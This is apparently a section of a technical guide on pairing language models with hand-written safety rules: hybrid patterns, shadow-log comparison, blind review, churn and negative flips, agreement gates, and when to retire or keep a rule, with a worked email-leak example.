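These products all combine learned and hand-written parts, and the order in which the parts act affects what can go wrong. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to connect a language model with rules, two of which are especially relevant to safety decisions.

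In "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose", the model proposes an action and a rule allows or refuses it. For example, a customer service agent might propose a refund, and a rule would refuse any amount above its limit. After a refusal, the model receives the reason and can try again a limited number of times. Waymo's validation layer has a similar role in driving, although it is partly learned. The rules limit what can happen, but they don't ensure that an allowed action is good. The catalogue has only a demonstration of this pattern and no measurement that isolates its effect.

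In a "Fail-Safe Union", the rules and the model each produce a decision, and the system applies the stricter one. A payment system might rank its options, from least to most strict, as release, hold and block. If either the rules or the model blocks a payment, the system blocks it, even if the other releases it. If the model fails to answer, the system treats that as a hold. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, a fixed allow rule can let an action through without the classifier checking it.

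The best figures for this pattern come from an invoice-payment agent that a team built at a hackathon. Of 300 synthetic invoices that it should not have paid, the agent paid 178 with the model alone, 89 with code checks alone, and none when either could block a payment. The team had added checks before this test, so an earlier blind test is a better guide. In that test, the agent paid 337 of 600 with the model alone, 174 with the checks alone, and 29 with both. If the two had failed independently, about 98 would have got past both. The actual number was lower, probably because the checks used amounts and account details while the model read the text. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the test.

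A union also combines the false alarms of the rules and the model. In the first test, the union held seven of 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held two. The catalogue advises against this pattern where stopping is itself harmful, as with an emergency call. Where a model outage would hold up too much, the catalogue suggests using the rules' decision and recording that the model was unavailable.

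Handschuh and colleagues contrast these designs with a fault they call "Silent Rule Override", in which code outside the rules changes a verdict before the rules receive it. In one system they inspected, a model judged whether a person's answer met a condition. A hidden function changed some of its "yes" verdicts to "no" and resolved "unclear" verdicts to either "yes" or "no". When the model was unavailable, the function recorded "yes". The rules then acted on the altered verdict, and the only record of the change was a note in a text field.

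Such code would also spoil a shadow comparison, because the log would contain corrected answers recorded as the model's own. A team could measure 99% agreement with its rule baseline when part of that agreement came from the correction. The team can avoid this by logging the model's original answer and making the correction a visible rule that acts on it.

### When a model alone did as well

Adding rules doesn't always improve the result. Handschuh and colleagues built a rule engine for such combinations, and they report four situations in which a model alone matched the combined system or did better:

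- In simulated intake interviews of up to 48 questions, a model with the rules in its prompt decided at least 58 of 60 cases correctly, compared with 60 of 60 for the combined system.
- In a review of five clean documents, the model alone was right in all 12 runs. It cost 0.28 cents instead of 0.72 and took a third of the time.
- In interviews of 64 and 96 questions, the two cost about the same once the provider's discount for repeated input was included, so cost alone was no reason to add rules.
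- A small open model extracted 60% of values correctly by itself and 45% in the combined system, because a rule that demanded exact quotations rejected correct answers.

The combined system was more accurate than the model alone in long interviews. The model alone got 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 at 96 questions, while the combined system made no errors in its 770 runs. Most of these measurements used synthetic cases and one family of models, so the length at which rules begin to help may differ with real cases or other models.

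In a simulated telephone triage service, the model alone initially got 274 of 280 calls right, against 243 for the combined system. Using the logged verdicts, the researchers traced the combined system's errors to a single fault in the part that judged callers' answers. After they corrected it, the system got 278 of 280 calls right, and 199 of 200 with new callers. It then matched the model alone, at a lower cost per call.

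## How to sort disagreements and decide what happens to the rules

A single fault caused the combined system's errors in the telephone triage test. Thousands of disagreements in a shadow log may likewise come from a handful of causes, some of which have nothing to do with how well either system judges a case. Teams save a lot of work by first removing disagreements with technical causes, then separating the protections the model drops from those it adds, and only then asking people which system was right.

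### Technical causes

Suppose a rule blocks a card after five declined attempts in ten minutes. The model uses the same count, but its data arrive two minutes late. During an attack, the rule may count six attempts while the model's count is still three. The log records a disagreement, although the model might have blocked the payment if it had received the current count.

*Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) finds that how stale an input gets depends mainly on the time window it covers, not on how much work it takes to compute. A two-minute delay matters a great deal to a ten-minute count but hardly at all to a 90-day average. *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last Mile Delivery Marketplace* (2025) reports much longer delays, with some inputs reaching the live model one to two days late. Other inputs had expired but remained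 in the system because each upload overwrote existing entries without promptly deleting expired ones.

Timestamps are not enough to reconstruct the data each system had. An event from 12:01 may arrive at 12:05, so a later search for everything before 12:03 will return a record that neither system had at 12:03. *USDB* (2026), which describes ByteDance's storage for recommender systems, concludes that engineers also need a version marker showing which records the live model read. The simplest solution is to log the input values themselves, though this takes more storage.

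Twitter's (now X's) *Diffy* (2015) measures technical noise by sending each request to the new code and to two copies of the old code. If the new code differs from the old about as often as the two old copies differ from each other, the tool ignores the difference. A second copy of a deterministic rule would reveal little unless the team gave it the model's version of the shared inputs. Any disagreement between the two copies would then come from differences in the input data.

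The model adds its own noise near its threshold. Engineers can estimate this noise by training the same model twice, as *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) does, and counting how often the two copies differ. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that two models become less likely to disagree on a case as their confidence in it rises. The team should label threshold noise in the log but keep these cases, because a dangerous case just below the threshold is still a miss.

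The log should also record failures separately from judgements. Handschuh and colleagues treat a failed call, a badly formatted reply, an unclear judgement and a logical "unknown" as four different results. If the log records a timeout as "pass", reviewers will look for the reasoning behind a decision that the model never made.

Technical disagreements can still be harmful. A data feed that is two minutes late in shadow deployment will also be late when the model is in control, so the team has to repair the fault and run the comparison again rather than hide the fault by subtracting the affected cases from the total.

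### Dropped and added protections

A single agreement rate doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement. If the rule stops a case that the model allows, switching to the model would remove a protection that people may rely on. If only the model stops a case, it may have caught a new danger or raised a new false alarm.

Guidance on diagnostic tests from the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, illustrates this with 572 people who take both a new test and an older one. The tests agree on 96.5% of them, but the new test is positive for only 40 of the 59 people who test positive on the older one, or 67.8%. Another new test with the same overall agreement is positive for 40 of 41. The FDA therefore recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative results, and discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone.

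Severity matters as much as direction. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) compared ways to choose which of an AI's judgements a person should check. Choosing only by how likely the person was to disagree worked less well than also considering how much each judgement affected the final prediction. For a safety rule, that means sorting dropped protections by how much harm they would cause if the rule was right.

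### Blind review

Reviewers can give each case one of four verdicts: the rule was right, the model was right, both were wrong, or there is no settled standard. Both can be wrong only when there are more than two possible answers. For example, the rule may block a payment and the model may release it when the right decision was to hold it for a check. "No settled standard" applies when competent people read the same policy and still disagree. Those cases should go to whoever owns the policy, because a forced verdict would reflect the reviewers' preferences.

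*Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus* describes a similar way of sorting disagreements in a laboratory. Software and technicians read the same culture plates for resistant bacteria, and a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the images on which they differed. The reviewers found background pigment that had caused software errors, borderline colours, and colonies that the technician had missed. Each of these needs a different response, and only the missed colonies show that the software was better.

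Reviewers should not see either system's answer before they judge a case. People who see an answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect called anchoring. The rule's answer has an extra advantage because it is the official decision, so a reviewer who overrules it may have to explain why. In the MARS-ED trial, doctors who had already made a plan almost never changed it after seeing a risk score, though that may just be because the score was not very informative.

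Reviewers can still learn what the rule decided when one column of the log is hidden, because the case file may contain the word "declined" or a customer's complaint about being blocked. They will also soon work it out if the queue contains only dropped protections, since the rule stopped every one of those cases. A better queue mixes dropped protections, added protections and agreements in random order. At least two people judge each case separately, a third decides when they differ, and the team reports how often they differed.

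After judging disagreements, teams may also be tempted to correct the original results, a practice known as discrepant resolution. In another FDA example, 220 people take a new test and an older one, and the two tests disagree on nine of them. A reliable third test supports the new one in eight of the nine. If the researchers then change the older test's results to match, apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would also raise apparent agreement, because the changes can only turn disagreements into agreements. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* avoids this problem by reporting what the investigators found about each disagreement and leaving the original performance figures unchanged.

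### Why the rule exists

Even if reviewers side with the model on every recent case, the rule may still be useful. If a rule guards against something that happens once in five years, a three-month shadow run has a 95% chance of containing no example of it.

Before calling a rule obsolete, the team should find out which incident, law or contract led to it, whether the same danger could recur, and what else would now prevent it. Recording this is far easier when the rule is being written. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a production system whose developers tag each rule edit with its date and, where applicable, the kind of failure that prompted it. For an older rule, a good place to look is the incident reports from the weeks before it appeared.

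Once the team knows why a rule was written, it can rebuild the original case, vary the details and test the model on the results. These tests give weak evidence about how often the model would fail, but running them is better than waiting five years. If nobody can find out why the rule was written, the team should still retire it, but more slowly.

### Errors among the agreements

In the FDA's example of 220 people, the new test makes eight errors, and the older test gives the same wrong answer in seven of those cases. Someone who reviewed only the nine disagreements would find only one of the new test's errors. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by resolving disagreements alone, and advises checking at least some of the agreements too.

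*Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem with two learned models that rate the severity of network traffic records. The models were both wrong on the same 13.4% of 82,332 records, compared with the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent. The system takes the more severe rating whenever the models disagree, but the models had agreed on 91% of the records it still rated too low.

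That figure partly reflects the design, because taking the more severe rating had already removed most of the low ratings among disagreements. The published counts imply that the share was about 41% beforehand, which is still a lot for a review of disagreements to miss. A larger version of one model was slightly more accurate and reduced disagreements from 15.3% to 13.8%, but the share of records rated too low rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. More accurate models can leave fewer disagreements for people to check without removing the most dangerous errors.

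Agreement between two systems is stronger evidence when they work differently. In *EviSearch* (2026), one AI agent reads a whole publication, including the figures, while another reads only selected pages as text. Their errors overlap only partly, so the disagreements contain a high share of the errors. A rule and a model trained on its decisions are probably more like McDonnell's pair than EviSearch's. The value of agreement also depends on which answer the systems agree on. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) found that agreement on "urgent clinician review" was unreliable in all five pairs of models it tested, while agreement on self-care might be safe to accept with audits.

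### A budget of 1,000 reviews

Suppose a company filters outgoing email for leaks of customer data. It has run a model in shadow on 200,000 messages, fixed the technical faults, and can review 1,000 messages. Every number in the table is an assumption. Severity depends on the type of data that the rule detected, such as medical records (high) or postal addresses (low).

| Group | Messages | Reviewed | Leaks found | Estimated leaks in the group |
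|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rule stops it, high severity | 150 | 150 | 12 | 12 |
| Only the rule stops it, medium severity | 250 | 150 | 15 | 25 |
| Only the rule stops it, low severity | 500 | 100 | 4 | 20 |
| Only the model stops it | 2,400 | 200 | 30 | 360 |
| Both stop it | 3,000 | 50 | 40 | 2,400 |
| Both pass it | 193,700 | 350 | 1 | 553 |

The company reviews every high-severity message that the model would newly let through, because there are few of them and each could do serious harm. It reviews a random sample from each of the other groups.

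The reviewers found 31 leaks that only the rule stopped and 30 that only the model stopped. These counts can't be compared directly, because the reviewers checked 400 of the 900 dropped protections but only 200 of the 2,400 added ones. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives about 57 leaks (roughly 40 to 75) that only the rule stops and about 360 (roughly 250 to 470) that only the model stops. A team that skips this scaling will underrate any model that adds more protections than it drops.

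The result for messages that both systems pass is much less certain. The single leak found there represents an estimated 553 leaks, with a 95% interval from 14 to about 3,000, so the model's recall could be anywhere from about 47% to 97%. Moving the 350 reviews to the disagreements would make the comparison between the two systems more precise, but the company would have no evidence about leaks that both miss.

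If the company has some idea where shared misses occur, it could do perhaps 250 of the 350 reviews there and use the rest on a random sample of the remainder. In McDonnell's data, both models rated 448 dangerous records as normal. Reviewing the records with the highest estimated risk, up to 15% of all traffic, would have covered 411 of them. Most teams can review far less than 15% of their traffic, and the researchers needed labelled data to build the ranking. The random sample is still necessary because a targeted search finds only the kinds of leak that somebody already suspects.

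### Churn and negative flips

Engineers faced similar problems when they replaced one learned model with another. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google, 2016) defines churn as the share of cases on which the old and new models give different answers. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new model corrects errors on 1% of cases and changes nothing else, churn is 1%, and labelling ten differences is enough to show that it is better. If it instead corrects errors on 10% of cases and makes new ones on 9%, churn is 19%, and engineers need to label almost 1,000 differences to show the same improvement.

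Churn causes problems beyond labelling. The fraud-detection company Sift notes in *Does Your Model Launch Have a SafetyNet?* that even an improvement reduces stability, because customers build their own procedures around the scores. However, *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) points out that correcting an error is desirable and that replacing one wrong answer with another does no damage.

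*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) therefore counts negative flips separately from average accuracy. It compares two image classifiers that differ only in their random starting values. Both were 78.3% accurate, yet they gave different answers on 10.4% of images. If half of those differences are new errors, replacing one classifier with the other introduces errors on 5.2% of images without improving accuracy.

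A new model that copies the old one exactly has no negative flips, but also no improvements. Yan and colleagues trained a new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right. In one experiment, this reduced negative flips from 6.4% to 2.4% of images and left the error rate almost unchanged, at about 30%.

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea by studying how predictions differ among models that are almost equally accurate. Since many such models usually exist, a team may be able to choose one that drops fewer protections without losing accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) shows that an update can also lose robustness on particular inputs, which matters for a filter that people try to trick.

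A single negative flip rate is still too coarse for a safety decision. In the email example, the model's 2,097 negative flips are the 57 leaks it newly lets through and about 2,040 harmless messages it newly stops. Most of these flips are only an inconvenience, and the total would hardly change if the number of leaks let through doubled.

### Setting the gate

A good agreement gate sets a separate limit for each direction and level of severity. The team should compare each limit with the unfavourable end of the confidence interval rather than with the estimate. The email company might have chosen these limits:

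| Condition | Limit | Result | Passed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity leaks that only the rule stops | 0, with at least 60 confirmed leaks of this kind that the rule catches | 12 | No |
| Other leaks that only the rule stops | 80 | 45, at most about 64 | Yes |
| Harmless messages that only the model stops | 2,200 | 2,040, at most about 2,150 | Yes |

The gate needs a minimum of 60 confirmed leaks because a short run with no leaks would easily meet a limit of zero misses. If the rule catches about 60 leaks and the model catches all of them too, the team can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 5% of such leaks. The gate should also require a minimum number of reviews of messages that both the rule and the model pass, and set the number of shared misses the company will accept.

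The team should write down the limits, the end date and the rules for excluding data before anyone looks at the results. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, rules fixed in advance covered even a day on the boundary between two phases and a day when the host computer was shut down, so the monitor's developer couldn't exclude those days just because they looked bad.

Checking the results repeatedly makes a model more likely to pass by luck. If a team tests two equally good systems every week for ten weeks and stops at the first difference significant at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of finding one. Testing many candidate models on the same data has a similar effect, as Cormier and colleagues warn. The team can analyse the results once, on the planned date, or use a statistical method designed for repeated analysis. It can still stop early if the model turns out to be dangerous, because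 stopping for that reason can't let a bad model through.

A gate on overall agreement fails for a different reason, which is that it penalizes the model for correcting the rule's mistakes. The email systems disagree on 3,300 of 200,000 messages, so the model's 98.35% agreement would fail a 99% gate. An exact copy of the rule would pass with 100%, although it would miss about 360 leaks that the model catches and wrongly stop about 840 messages that the model lets through. To reach 99%, the developers could let through 1,300 of the messages that only the model stops. If they chose these at random, about 195 of them would be leaks.

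Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* that training a model under a limit on churn, meaning how much its predictions differ from the old model's, is equivalent to distillation, in which the new model learns to imitate the old model's outputs. A team that keeps adjusting a model until it passes an agreement gate is therefore teaching it to copy the rule, including the rule's mistakes.

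### When to retire the rule

The case for retiring a rule is strongest when the rule no longer serves a purpose, as happened to rules that identified network traffic by port number. In this situation, reviewers find no real danger among the cases that only the rule stops, the model handles reconstructions of the original incident, and no law requires the rule. Keeping it would stop harmless cases and make every later change harder for no benefit.

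Leaving a retired rule running in shadow for a time is sensible, because the team can restore it quickly if it flags a case that later proves dangerous. The period needs an end date, or the team will keep maintaining a rule it has officially removed.

### When to keep it as a check

A rule that can only block the model's approvals cannot add misses. This arrangement works best when misses are severe, stopping is safe and the rule is rarely wrong when it blocks something the model approved. If stopping is dangerous, the system needs a tested safe state, as in Simplex.

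A rule that is kept also stops harmless cases. In the email example, keeping the rule for high-severity data would prevent 12 leaks and wrongly stop 138 messages. This is worthwhile if a leak does more than 11.5 times as much harm as a wrongly stopped message. The threshold is 9 times for medium-severity data and 24 times for low-severity data. A leaked medical record easily exceeds the threshold, but a leaked postal address may not.

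In McDonnell and colleagues' results, taking the more severe of two ratings cut the share of records rated too low from 4.8% to 2.2%. The published counts imply that the share rated too high rose from about 14.4% to 18.5%, or about 1.6 more ratings that were too high for each dangerous error avoided. A further check sent analysts the cases that both models rated normal with some uncertainty, which made up 6.8% of all records. This reduced the share rated too low by only another 0.5 percentage points, or about 14 reviews for each error avoided.

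These ratios leave out alert fatigue, which wrong stops can also cause. An extra check can also make a system less accurate overall. In Pal and colleagues' tests of Uber's filter, false alarms from the added deny list lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 94.9%. A check therefore has to pass its own gate. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) does something similar for a model that can withhold its answer, setting the threshold for withholding by how many correct answers would be lost on separate test data.

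### When to keep it for some cases

Some rules should continue to decide a limited set of cases, such as those that a law defines exactly or that are too rare to test. Handschuh and colleagues call this "Division by Competence", where the rules decide the cases they can and the model handles the rest.

The strongest example is a triage system for maternal and newborn emergencies in India that went into use in June 2026. According to *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026), a language model extracts symptoms from a patient's message, and rules written by clinicians determine how urgent the case is. The developers had enough labelled data to train a model for the whole task, but decided against it because medical staff could not have read or edited the resulting policy, and every change would have required retraining. In their tests, the version with rules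 had 84% recall and 59% precision, compared with 57% and 65% for an alternative that used a knowledge base. The version with rules was also faster and cost less. When the system makes a mistake, the team can tell whether the model misread a symptom or the clinicians need to change a rule.

Teams should use a feature that anyone can check, such as the type of data in an email, to decide which cases go back to the old component. Sending cases back whenever the new model seems likely to be wrong is hard to do well. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested this on language model updates by sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. This also lost some of the new model's correct answers, and only one of the three updates they discuss in detail gained clearly, by 1.8 percentage points. Their tests used small models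 on exam questions, mathematics and programming, so a narrow safety rule might do better as a fallback.

The email company could reasonably combine these outcomes by letting the model decide most messages, keeping the rule as a check for high-severity data and probably for medium, and retiring the low-severity patterns after finding out why somebody wrote them. It should keep the 12 high-severity leaks as permanent tests for later versions, because retraining can cause negative flips. But it can't use them to measure average performance, because the developers will have tuned every later version to pass them.
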